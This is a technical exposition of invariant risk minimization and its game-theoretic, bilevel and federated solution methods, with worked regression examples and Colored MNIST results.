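# Solving the invariant risk minimization problem itself: games, bilevel optimization, Bayesian and sparse methods

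## The constrained problem and what would count as solving it

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a way of training predictive models on data from several sources so that their predictions stay accurate on data from new ones. It is an approach to out-of-distribution generalization, which means prediction on data that differ systematically from the training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with an example about photographs. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow", but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

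Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the data and minimizes the average error. Pooling discards useful information about which source each example came from. For example, if 80 percent of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90 percent in another's, the link between cows and grass varies with the source, while the link between cows and their shape does not. IRM keeps the sources separate and searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

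IRM can be written as a two-line optimization problem, but almost nobody solves it in that form. Most work on IRM uses a simpler substitute with a penalty term, and its record is mixed. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped invent the method, calls the evidence that it improves on ERM limited. It is hard to tell whether the idea or the substitute is at fault without a clear definition of a true solution.

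### The problem as stated

An *environment* $e$ is one source of training data, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The *risk* $R^e(f)$ of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss in that environment, for instance its mean squared error. IRM splits the predictor into a *representation* $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a *classifier*, or *head*, $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The head is usually the last layer in a neural network and the list of coefficients on the features in regression, where the literature still calls it a classifier.

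With a set of training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$, the problem of Arjovsky and colleagues reads:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

Minimizing the sum alone is ERM. The added condition, the *invariance constraint*, requires a single head to reach, in every environment, the lowest risk that any head could reach there with the given representation. A representation and head that together meet this condition form an *invariant predictor*. For squared error and cross-entropy, with no restriction on the form of the head, the best head outputs the average label for each value of the features. The constraint then means that wherever two environments share a feature value, the average label at that value must be the same in both. Grass fails the constraint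 in the cow example because the share of cows among grassy pictures changes from country to country.

A solution must be feasible, meaning it satisfies the constraint, and have the lowest summed risk among all feasible pairs. Feasibility alone is easy to achieve, and a feasible pair can be useless for prediction. For example, a representation that maps every input to zero carries no information, so the best any head can do is predict a constant. If the average label is the same in every environment, the same constant is optimal in each one, and the predictor is perfectly invariant.

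IRM is harder than a standard bilevel problem, where an outer objective depends on the solution of an inner optimization. In the standard problem, the inner problem has a solution for each outer choice, and an algorithm can follow that solution as the outer choice changes. IRM has one inner problem per environment, and these problems must have a solution in common. For most representations they don't, so an algorithm has no shared solution to follow. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, attribute the difficulty of exact implementation to this simultaneous minimization. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, go further and claim that the environments can agree only if each inner problem has more than one solution. That is too strong as a general claim, because the regression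 below has a shared solution although each inner problem has only one. But it does describe heads with more coefficients than data points, where many heads fit equally well.

The outer problem is also hard to solve, because its objective need not be convex even when the loss is. The prediction depends on $\Phi$ and $w$ through their composition, which can make the objective non-convex, and a descent method can then stop at a local minimum that is not global. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the whole program as highly non-convex.

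The usual way round all this is IRMv1, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed alongside the full problem. Multiplying the features by a constant and dividing the head by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so they fix the head at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself. The constraint then becomes the statement that no rescaling of the output would lower the risk in any environment. For a risk that is convex in the head, this is the same as *stationarity*: the gradient of the risk with respect to the head is zero. IRMv1 penalizes departures from stationarity, with a weight $\lambda$:

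$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2.$$

Zhang and colleagues use the name IRMv0 for the same kind of penalty with a full, trainable head in place of the fixed 1. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noticed that, with a trainable head, shrinking the features and enlarging the head in proportion drives the penalty towards zero without changing any predictions. IRMv0 also penalizes violations of the constraint rather than ruling them out. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that this form matches the constrained problem when the inner problem is convex and $\lambda$ is infinite.

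### A regression with a known answer

The original paper contains an example small enough to solve by hand. Two inputs are available for predicting $Y$. One of them, $X_1$, is a cause of $Y$, and the other, $X_2$, is an effect of it:

- $X_1$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s$;
- $Y = X_1 + N$, where the noise $N$ has variance $s$;
- $X_2 = Y + M$, where the noise $M$ has variance 1.

Only $s$ differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with variances of 10 and 20. Setting $s = 0.04$ in environment 1 and $s = 4$ in environment 2 gives a wider contrast. These values are the squares of two noise scales from their simulations.

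A linear predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ leaves the error $(1-a-b)X_1 + (1-b)N - bM$. The three terms are independent, so the risk is

$$R_s(a,b) = s(1-a-b)^2 + s(1-b)^2 + b^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives $a = 1-b$, and the derivative with respect to $b$ then gives $b = s/(1+s)$. The least-squares optimum is therefore $\left(\tfrac{1}{1+s},\ \tfrac{s}{1+s}\right)$, or (0.96, 0.04) in environment 1 and (0.20, 0.80) in environment 2. The weight on $X_2$ increases with $s$. When $s$ is small, $X_1$ almost determines $Y$ and $X_2$ is mostly noise, but when $s$ is large, $X_2$ is close to a copy of $Y$.

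ERM compromises between the two. In the summed risk, the total 4.04 replaces $s$ and the term $b^2$ appears twice, so $b = 4.04/6.04$. The pooled solution is (0.33, 0.67), which puts two thirds of the weight on the effect.

For the invariance constraint, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that with a linear representation and a linear head nothing is lost by fixing the head at 1. A coefficient pair is an invariant predictor exactly when its dot product with the gradient of the risk is zero in each environment. Written out and divided by 2, the condition is

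$$b^2 = s\,\bigl[(a+b)(1-a-b) + b(1-b)\bigr].$$

Neither the left side nor the bracket contains $s$, so the equation can hold for two different values of $s$ only if the bracket is zero. Then $b$ is also zero, which leaves $a(1-a) = 0$. Only two predictors, (0, 0) and (1, 0), satisfy the constraint, and the same is true for any two distinct positive variances. The average training risk is 4.04 for (0, 0) and 2.02 for (1, 0), so the IRM solution is (1, 0), which predicts $Y$ from its cause and ignores its effect.

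The constraint can also rule out a feature that is almost right. For example, the best coefficient for the single feature $X_1 + 0.01X_2$ is 0.9974 in environment 1 and 0.9998 in environment 2, so no head is optimal in both.

Suppose that $X_2$ reverses its sign at test time while $s$ stays at 4. The error becomes $(1-a+b)X_1 + (1+b)N + bM$, and the risks are as follows.

| Predictor $(a, b)$ | Risk, $s = 0.04$ | Risk, $s = 4$ | Average training risk | Risk with $X_2$ reversed, $s = 4$ |
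|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0) | 0.08 | 8.00 | 4.04 | 8.0 |
| Invariant (1, 0) | 0.04 | 4.00 | 2.02 | 4.0 |
| ERM (0.33, 0.67) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 18.7 |

After the reversal, ERM's risk is more than twice that of always predicting zero. On the two training environments, though, its average risk is a third of the invariant predictor's, so comparing average error on held-out data from those environments would lead to the wrong choice. The only sign of the problem is in the column for environment 1, where ERM's risk is about eleven times the invariant predictor's because the high-variance environment dominates the pooled fit.

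### Colored MNIST

The standard test case for classification, also from the original paper, has the same structure. It uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Arjovsky and colleagues give digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flip the label at random in 25 percent of cases. They colour each image red or green according to the final label, then flip the colour at random in 20 percent of cases in one training environment, 10 percent in the other and 90 percent in the test environment.

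A rule that uses only the colour is therefore right 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments, and 10 percent of the time in the test. Label noise limits a rule that uses only the digit to at most 75 percent accuracy, but its accuracy is the same in every environment. In the original experiment, ERM reached 87.4 percent in training and 17.1 percent in the test, while IRMv1 reached 70.8 and 66.9 percent. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0 percent in the test. For a network of that kind, solving Colored MNIST would mean reaching roughly 73 percent at every colour-flip rate.

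The 66.9 percent somewhat overstates IRMv1's performance. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) observe in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that its settings were chosen using scores that included the test environment. Even so, it falls about six points short of the grey-image network, and the cause can't be determined from the number alone.

### Three ways to miss the solution

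The cause could be *relaxation error*, which means that the method solves a changed problem. The finite $\lambda$ in IRMv1 is one source of this error, and the regression shows how slowly it can shrink as $\lambda$ grows. Starting from (1, 0), a little weight on $X_2$ lowers the summed risk immediately, while the penalty, if $a$ adjusts to match, grows only with the fourth power of that weight. The minimum of IRMv1 therefore keeps some weight on $X_2$ for every finite $\lambda$. Increasing $\lambda$ a thousandfold, from 1,000 to 1,000,000, only reduces that weight from about 0.08 to about 0.008.

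The scalar head is another source, although it does no harm in the linear regression. Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, and let the representation be any function of them. In one case, the labels have 10 percent noise and the training environments have colour-flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. With an unrestricted head, the solution to the IRM problem uses the digit alone, and its loss (half the squared error) is 0.18 in every environment. A scalar head imposes only one equation per environment, a weaker constraint that predictors using the colour can also satisfy. One of these predictors has a lower training loss, so it becomes the solution. At a colour-flip rate of 0.9, this predictor's loss is 0.38, worse than the 0.28 of plain ERM. Adding training environments with colour-flip rates below 0.28 does not change the solution.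 Kamath and colleagues used exact distributions and solved the equations directly, so neither a poor search nor a shortage of data can explain the result.

*Optimization error* is an unfinished or misdirected search for the solution to a problem that may itself be the right one. Zhang and colleagues found a good deal of it on Colored MNIST. They kept the objectives from earlier studies but computed each training step on about 1,000 images instead of all 50,000. IRMv0's accuracy, averaged over nineteen colour-flip rates, rose from 65.4 to 68.4 percent, and the range across seven methods narrowed from 65.4–67.9 percent to 67.7–68.8 percent. Much of the earlier ranking of objectives on this benchmark therefore seems to have reflected how well each had been optimized. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to the randomness of small batches, which helps a search leave a poor local minimum.

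*Sampling error* arises because the constraint concerns expected losses, which a finite sample can only estimate. Enforcing the constraint exactly on those estimates can do harm. Suppose a sample from the regression matches the population exactly, except that the slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone is 0.99 in environment 1 and 1.00 in environment 2. The exact constraint then has no solution near (1, 0). Its only solutions are the zero predictor and one other whose coefficients are within 0.00001 of zero. If the two slopes are swapped, two solutions appear near (1, 0), with weights of about 0.02 and −0.02 on $X_2$. The standard error of this slope is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for a thousand examples, so errors of this size are common. Kamath and colleagues report the same fragility in their two-bit problem, where shifting the flip rates of three environments by at most 0.005 turned the scalar-head solution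 into the zero predictor. They add that IRMv1 at a moderate $\lambda$ may tolerate such noise better than an exact method would.

With a large network, finite data can instead make the constraint too easy to satisfy. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that the squared gradient in IRMv1 is at most a constant times the training risk, so a network that fits its training data almost perfectly has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. They present this as a weakness of IRMv1, but the original constraint has it too. If a network memorizes the sample and has zero loss in every environment, no other head can do better, so the constraint holds exactly on the sample.

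These errors don't bear on whether the IRM problem is the right one to solve. A recent theory text, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), lists several ways invariant training can fail: too few environments, environment labels that do not expose the mechanism, a representation that collapses to uninformative features, and a constrained problem that is poorly solved. Only the last is clearly a failure to solve the problem well. If a spurious feature behaves identically in all the training environments, an exact solver will use it, and Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in some settings the exact optimum relies on such features. Lopez-Paz calls the problem doubly underspecified, since training covers only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. More examples would fix only the second shortage.

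The methods that try to solve the problem more faithfully differ in which error they address. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives each environment its own head and has all of them predict with the average. This mainly addresses relaxation error, since the game drops the linear head of IRMv1 and so comes closer to the original problem, as *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) notes. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) addresses optimization error by bounding the heads' coefficients and proving that the players' moves converge. The bilevel method of Zhang and colleagues partly addresses both errors by differentiating through the training of the heads, though it keeps a gradient penalty. Hard gradient constraints remove the dependence on a finite $\lambda$ but leave the rest of the relaxation in place. Bayesian and sparse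 methods address sampling error, especially in large networks. Bayesian methods treat the head as uncertain when data are scarce, and sparse methods limit how many features the model may use.

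## Giving each environment its own classifier and playing a game

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* treats the search for an invariant predictor as a game between the environments, each of which has its own head.

### The game and its equilibria

Fix a representation $\Phi$ and suppose there are $n$ training environments. Each environment $e$ is a player that controls one head, $w^e$. The prediction in every environment comes from the ensemble

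$$\bar w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q} w^q,$$

and player $e$ chooses $w^e$ to minimize the risk $R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)$ in its own environment while the other heads stay fixed. In classification, each head outputs a score for every class, and the ensemble averages the scores before turning them into probabilities. The heads are at a *Nash equilibrium* when no player can lower its own risk by changing only its own head. The full problem is to find the representation and the equilibrium with the lowest summed risk.

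The link to IRM assumes that adding two allowed heads, or multiplying one by any number, gives another allowed head. Linear heads meet this condition, and so do kernel methods and boosted ensembles with no limit on the number of components. Under this assumption, the ensemble predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors.

Suppose first that a head $w$ is optimal in every environment, and take any $n$ allowed heads whose average is $w$. If player $e$ changes its head, the new ensemble is still an allowed head, because the set of allowed heads is closed under sums and scaling. No allowed head has a lower risk than $w$ in environment $e$, so the player gains nothing. This holds for every player, so the heads are at an equilibrium.

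Now suppose that the heads are at an equilibrium but their average is not optimal in some environment $e$. Then some allowed head $w'$ has a lower risk there. Player $e$ can switch to

$$\tilde w^e = n\,w' - \sum_{q\neq e} w^q,$$

which is also an allowed head. The other heads cancel, the new ensemble is exactly $w'$, and player $e$ has lowered its risk. This contradicts the equilibrium, so the average must have been optimal in every environment.

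The switch to $\tilde w^e$ shows that a single player can cancel the other heads, whatever they are, and turn the ensemble into any allowed head. This is why the players must agree at an equilibrium, and it also causes the training problems described below.

In the theorem, the game keeps the original constraint without relaxing it and permits nonlinear heads, so it excludes the extra solutions that Kamath and colleagues found with a scalar head. But the game doesn't make the constraint easier to meet. If a representation has no invariant predictor, the game on that representation has no equilibrium. An equilibrium also may not be useful, since the constant predictor based on the zero representation can be one. The outer minimization over $\Phi$ still has to find the useful equilibria.

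Neural networks of a fixed size do not satisfy the assumption, since the average of two such networks is generally a larger network. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* uses an approximation argument to cover ReLU networks of unlimited depth. These networks can approximate any integrable function arbitrarily well, and, for a loss such as cross-entropy, a small change in the scores makes only a small change in the risk. The paper's experiments use heads with two hidden layers of 390 units, so the theorem describes an idealized version of them.

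### Training with a fixed or a learned representation

The training algorithm is a form of *best-response dynamics*, in which the players take turns optimizing their own choices while the others' choices stay fixed. It has two versions.

F-IRM fixes the representation, normally to the identity, so that the heads receive the raw input:

1. Environment 1 updates its head by a step of stochastic gradient descent on its own risk, computed with the ensemble's predictions.
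2. The other environments do the same in turn.
3. The cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

V-IRM also learns the representation $\Phi$, updating it between rounds of play with a gradient step on the summed risk of all environments. In the 2020 experiments with two environments, it updates each head by one step, then the representation by one step, and repeats.

Neither version is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* states that no known method was guaranteed to find one in games of this kind, and adopts best-response dynamics because it is simple and widely used. A single gradient step is also far from a best response, which would fully minimize the player's risk before the next turn.

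Another gap in V-IRM is that its representation step treats the current heads as constants. The step lowers the training risk of the current ensemble without accounting for how changing $\Phi$ would move the equilibrium, and it has no term that favours representations on which an equilibrium exists. It can therefore strengthen a spurious feature that lowers the summed risk. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* mentions a later version of the game by Zhang and colleagues that keeps the two-level structure during training.

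### When the identity representation is enough

F-IRM uses the identity as its representation, which keeps every feature, even though IRM is supposed to work by finding a representation that leaves spurious features out. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* justifies this choice with a second theorem, whose conclusion is that the game on the raw input recovers every invariant predictor obtainable from any representation in a certain class.

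The theorem requires the representations in that class to be bijective, so that the input can be reconstructed from the features. They must also be smooth enough, and the set of heads must be very large, consisting of all functions whose $p$-th power is integrable. Under these conditions, the choice of representation makes no difference because the head can compensate for it. A head $w$ acting on $\Phi(x)$ is the same predictor as the head $w\circ\Phi$ acting on $x$, and a head $u$ acting on $x$ is the same as $u\circ\Phi^{-1}$ acting on $\Phi(x)$.

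However, a bijective representation cannot discard a spurious feature. In the regression from the previous section, the invariant solution drops $X_2$, which cannot be reconstructed from $X_1$, so its representation is not bijective. With the identity or any other bijection, the best unrestricted head in each environment uses both inputs. The two least-squares solutions, (0.96, 0.04) and (0.20, 0.80), differ, so the set of invariant predictors is empty.

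The theorem assumes that this set is not empty. This is a strong condition because it requires the best possible predictor from the full input to be the same in every environment. That predictor would also minimize the sum of the risks, so ERM would find it with enough data. *Linear Regression Games* makes the corresponding point for linear models, where ERM, IRM and the game should all perform well if the least-squares solutions agree. The theorem therefore justifies the identity only where ERM would also succeed.

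*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* also argues, in an appendix, that the game with the identity recovers the predictor that uses only the causes of $Y$. It writes $Y$ as a function of its causes plus noise, and concludes that no predictor can have a squared error below the variance of the noise. That step requires the noise to be independent of every input. An input that is an effect of $Y$ breaks this condition because it carries information about the noise. In the regression, the noise has variance 4 in environment 2, yet the predictor (0.20, 0.80) has a risk of 0.8.

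Colored MNIST also fails the condition. When the digit and the colour indicate different labels, the digit is right in 43 percent of cases in the environment with 20 percent colour flips, and in 25 percent of cases in the environment with 10 percent flips. The best classifier on the full image therefore differs between the two environments. F-IRM with unrestricted heads then has no equilibrium, so the theorem would not explain good performance on this dataset.

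### The results over ten runs

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* tests both versions on Colored MNIST and three similarly constructed datasets. The task is to distinguish clothing from footwear in Colored Fashion MNIST, and circles from squares in Colored Desprites. In Structured Noise Fashion MNIST, the position of a small square patch replaces colour. All four datasets use the label noise and flip rates of the original Colored MNIST. The table gives mean test accuracy in percent and its standard deviation over ten runs. The last column is for ERM on images without the spurious feature.

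| Dataset | ERM | F-IRM | V-IRM | IRMv1 | ERM, no spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 | 71.4 ± 0.7 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |
| Colored Desprites | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 | 67.0 ± 0.7 |
| Structured Noise Fashion MNIST | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 | 74.7 ± 0.5 |

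Both versions of the game do far better than ERM on every dataset. The game is clearly ahead of IRMv1 on Colored Fashion MNIST, but V-IRM is clearly behind IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. The other differences in means between the game and IRMv1 are small relative to the variation between runs.

The paper emphasizes the game's lower standard deviation, which is a practical advantage on Colored Fashion MNIST but means less elsewhere. On Colored Desprites, for example, V-IRM scores 50.0 ± 0.2, which is what guessing would achieve, since the tasks have two roughly equally common classes. The stopping rule may also account for some of the consistency, because it ends a run only after the training accuracy has fallen below a chosen level.

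A predictor that ignored the spurious feature would be about equally accurate in training and in the test. V-IRM comes close to this on Colored Fashion MNIST, with 69.0 percent in training and 70.2 percent in the test. On Structured Noise Fashion MNIST, F-IRM reaches only 51.5 percent in training but 62.0 percent in the test, and IRMv1 shows a similar gap, with 52.6 and 63.9 percent. Part of the test accuracy of both methods seems to come from overcorrection, which means using the position of the patch in the opposite direction to the one that helps in training. This can raise test accuracy because the correlation is reversed in the test.

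The game's networks also differed from the IRMv1 network. They used dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a different activation function, so we can't credit the ranking to the game alone.

### Why the ensemble oscillates

In the experiments, the training accuracy of the ensemble rises at first and then swings between two levels. The regression shows how this can happen. Suppose both heads start at zero, the representation is the identity, and each player makes an exact best response. Player 1 sets its head to twice its preferred coefficients minus the other head, and player 2 does the same with its own preferred coefficients.

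| Move | Head 1 | Head 2 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Player 1 | (1.92, 0.08) | (0, 0) | (0.96, 0.04) |
| Player 2 | (1.92, 0.08) | (−1.52, 1.52) | (0.20, 0.80) |
| Player 1 | (3.45, −1.45) | (−1.52, 1.52) | (0.96, 0.04) |
| Player 2 | (3.45, −1.45) | (−3.05, 3.05) | (0.20, 0.80) |
| After ten rounds | (15.63, −13.63) | (−15.23, 15.23) | (0.20, 0.80) |

The ensemble alternates between the least-squares solutions of the two environments and never converges. The separate heads move further apart, because each player has to cancel the other's last move before adding its own. Each coefficient of each head changes by another 1.52 every round, without limit.

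Very small steps lead to a different outcome. With linear heads and a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ by all players at once, head $e$ moves by $-\tfrac{\eta}{n}\nabla R^e(\bar w)$. The average of the heads then moves by

$$-\frac{\eta}{n^2}\sum_{e}\nabla R^e(\bar w),$$

which is a step of gradient descent on the summed risk. The ensemble follows the path of ERM and, in the regression, ends at the pooled solution (0.33, 0.67). Taking turns changes this very little when the steps are small. The separate heads still drift apart there, since the two environments' gradients cancel in the sum without being zero. A game played in this way is ordinary training with extra parameters.

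The networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* behave in neither of these ways. On Colored Fashion MNIST, the ensemble's training accuracy alternates between about 88 and 75 percent. Its output correlates strongly with colour when accuracy is high, and the correlation is close to zero when accuracy is low. The two heads correlate with colour in opposite directions.

The paper explains the cycle by looking at which examples produce errors. When the ensemble relies on colour, the errors come mainly from images whose colour is misleading. Environment 1 has more of these images, and training its head on them reduces the ensemble's reliance on colour until it has almost gone. Environment 2, where colour is right 90 percent of the time, trains next. Its errors now include many images that colour would have classified correctly, so training its head makes the ensemble rely on colour again.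 The swings are weak early in training and grow as the weights of the first head accumulate.

This account omits that an exact best response by environment 1 would still use colour, which predicts the label better there than the digit or garment does. The response would produce the classifier that ERM finds on environment 1 alone. On Colored MNIST, the paper reports a test accuracy of 10.9 percent for this baseline and 10.1 percent for its counterpart trained on environment 2. Exact best responses would therefore alternate between two classifiers that both rely on colour. The ensemble appears to reach a state with little reliance on colour because an incomplete update carries it past environment 1's own optimum, so that state is a product of the training dynamics rather than an approximation to an equilibrium.

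### The stopping rule

Since the oscillation does not die out, the result depends on when training stops. In longer runs of V-IRM on Colored Desprites, the oscillation continues steadily. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* uses a warm-up period of one pass through the data, which is about 230 steps on Colored MNIST, and then stops training as soon as the training accuracy falls below a threshold. The researchers chose this threshold by looking at the accuracy plot.

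The rule does not use test labels, but it relies on knowledge about the problem. It assumes that the state with lower training accuracy is the better one. This is reasonable when the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the invariant feature does, as it does by construction in Colored MNIST. If the digit were the better predictor, a fall in training accuracy could equally mean that the ensemble had stopped using the digit.

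In the regression, the two states have average training risks of 1.87 for (0.96, 0.04) and 0.72 for (0.20, 0.80), so a rule that picks the state with the higher training risk selects the first. This is a good choice because in the earlier test with $X_2$ reversed, the first state has a risk of 4.3 and the second 23.8, compared with 4.0 for the invariant solution. But this success depends on $X_2$ being almost useless in environment 1. With the variances of 10 and 20 from the original IRM paper, the two states are (0.09, 0.91) and (0.05, 0.95), and the rule again selects the first, which puts 91 percent of the weight on the effect.

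Setting the threshold requires a second piece of knowledge. If it is too high, the ensemble still relies on the spurious feature when training stops, and if it is too low, the rule can stop training when the ensemble has overcorrected. The training accuracies of F-IRM and V-IRM in the ten-run results range from 47.7 to 69.0 percent, so the stopping points differ widely between datasets. The researchers could check what low accuracy meant by plotting the ensemble's correlation with colour. This check requires identifying and measuring the spurious feature in advance, which isn't possible for a collection of photographs or medical scans with unknown shortcuts.

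The next player would immediately change the predictor chosen in this way, so it is also not an equilibrium, and the equivalence theorem does not apply to it. The practical evidence for the game therefore supports a particular training procedure with early stopping, not the equilibrium that the theorem covers.

### Federated versions

The game suits *federated learning*, which trains a shared model on data that remain with separate devices or institutions, called clients. *FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) treats each client as an environment. In its example, several hospitals collect mammograms. Differences in scanners and patient populations create correlations specific to each hospital, while the visible signs of cancer stay the same. Each hospital can train its own head locally, and a central server coordinates the representation.

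Gupta and colleagues identify three obstacles: the players have to wait for one another, accuracy oscillates, and learning the representation is slow. They make three changes in response.

- All clients update their heads at the same time.
- Each client responds to its opponents' past heads as well as their current ones. A buffer stores the most recent heads, five in the experiments shown.
- The representation step uses all the local data instead of a small batch.

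Simultaneous play saves time but does not remove the cycle. In the regression, if the heads start at zero and are updated simultaneously with exact responses, the ensemble alternates between (1.16, 0.84) and (0, 0), and the heads drift apart as before.

The buffer is the change meant to reduce oscillation. It acts as a moving average, so a sudden change in one head has less effect on the others. On Colored MNIST, the fixed-representation game oscillates at every step without a buffer, but only about every 50 rounds with one. Gupta and colleagues aim to make good stopping points easier to identify and do not claim to eliminate the oscillations. They keep the 2020 rule of stopping below a training-accuracy threshold. They list the game's lack of a penalty weight as an advantage over other methods, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

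In the published formula for the buffer, each client's objective adds the average of its opponents' past heads to their current heads, so it counts the opponents twice, while the final ensemble counts them once. Suppose two clients use only $X_1$ in the regression, where the correct coefficient is 1. If the heads converge, each head $w$ must satisfy $(w+2w)/2=1$, so each equals 2/3 and the ensemble predicts $\tfrac{2}{3}X_1$ instead of $X_1$. The fixed points of the smoothed game are therefore not, in general, the equilibria of the original game. Accuracy in a two-class problem would not reveal this, because shrinking all scores by the same factor does not change the predicted class.

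The buffer has little measured effect on accuracy. Over five runs on Colored MNIST, the fixed-representation game played in turns reaches a test accuracy of 66.6 ± 1.6 percent without the buffer and 66.8 ± 1.8 percent with it. The best mean, 68.3 ± 5.2 percent, comes from simultaneous play with a learned representation and no buffer. Standard federated averaging reaches 12.5 percent. All eight variants of the game have lower training accuracy than test accuracy, with training accuracy between 52.9 and 63.1 percent, which again suggests overcorrection.

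The gains in speed are larger. In the workshop version of *FL Games*, Gupta, Havaei and colleagues (2022) count the rounds of communication needed to reach what they call equilibrium. With a learned representation, the three changes together reduce the count from 455 to 128 on Colored Fashion MNIST, and from 558 to 102 on a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs with a black patch as the spurious feature. But test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version remains close to guessing, at 49.9 percent for the fastest variant. They also examine individual images with LIME, a method that estimates which pixels influenced a prediction, and find that the game's predictions depend on the shape and strokes of the digit but also on some background pixels.

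The closest test of whether solving the game more exactly helps is an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, who let each client take more gradient steps before the others respond, up to a full pass through its data. On Colored MNIST, the game then converges instead of oscillating, but test accuracy falls as the responses become more exact. This would be expected if the earlier accuracy depended on incomplete responses. They describe convergence as guaranteed and cite *Linear Regression Games*, but that paper's proof covers linear regression with bounded coefficients and does not extend to the networks in this experiment.

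## Bounding the heads so that the game has an equilibrium

In linear regression, the oscillation described in the previous section occurs because the game has no equilibrium. *Linear Regression Games* proves this, then limits the size of every coefficient in every head so that an equilibrium always exists. Under some further assumptions, training provably reaches it. However, the new equilibrium is usually not an invariant predictor.

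### Why the unbounded game has none

The paper fixes the representation to the identity, so each head is a list of coefficients on the raw inputs. It considers two environments and uses the sum of the heads, $\bar w = w_1 + w_2$, as the ensemble. Using the sum instead of the average changes only the scale of the heads. The features have mean zero, and none is an exact linear combination of the others, so each environment $e$ has a unique least-squares solution $w_e^*$.

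An unbounded player can always offset the other player's head, so environment 1 changes its head unless $\bar w = w_1^*$, and environment 2 changes its head unless $\bar w = w_2^*$. If the two solutions are equal, any pair of heads that adds up to the common solution is an equilibrium. If they differ, the game has no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomizes over heads.

The paper applies this result to the linear models of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which some features cause the label and others are spurious. A spurious feature is either an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause (a confounder) with it. If the causes are the only useful features, the least-squares solutions agree and ERM works too. If a confounder is present, the causes keep the same coefficients in both environments, but the coefficients of the spurious features generally differ. The game therefore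 has no equilibrium in exactly the cases where IRM should improve on ERM.

### How a bound creates one

*Linear Regression Games* restricts every coefficient of every head to the range from $-w^{\sup}$ to $w^{\sup}$, where $w^{\sup}$ is a positive number the user chooses. A 1952 theorem by Gérard Debreu then guarantees a pure equilibrium. The theorem requires each player to choose from a closed, bounded and convex set, and each player's payoff to be continuous, and concave in the player's own choice. Squared error already meets the condition on payoffs, so the theorem applies once the coefficients are bounded.

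The bound also breaks the equivalence between equilibria and invariant predictors, which requires each player to be able to cancel the other heads completely. A player can reach its bound before it has done so, and the game can then be at an equilibrium even though the combined predictor is not optimal in every environment.

For two environments, the paper gives an explicit formula for the equilibrium. Besides the conditions on the features already mentioned, it assumes that:

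- both least-squares solutions lie within the bounds;
- any feature whose least-squares coefficient differs between the environments is uncorrelated with every other feature.

The ensemble's coefficient on feature $i$ is then

$$\bar w_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } w^*_{1i} \text{ and } w^*_{2i} \text{ have opposite signs,}\\[2pt] \text{the one of } w^*_{1i},\,w^*_{2i} \text{ with the smaller absolute value} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

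The formula applies to each coefficient separately because the risk has a separate term for each disputed feature and the bound limits each coefficient individually. For example, let $w^{\sup}=2$ and take a feature whose least-squares coefficient is 0.3 in environment 1 and 0.8 in environment 2. At equilibrium, head 2's coefficient is 2 and head 1's is −1.7, so they sum to 0.3. This sum is optimal for environment 1, and environment 2 could lower its risk only by raising its coefficient, which is already at the limit. If environment 1's least-squares coefficient were −0.3, head 1 would need −2.3 to reach it, but the bound keeps it at −2, so the sum is zero.

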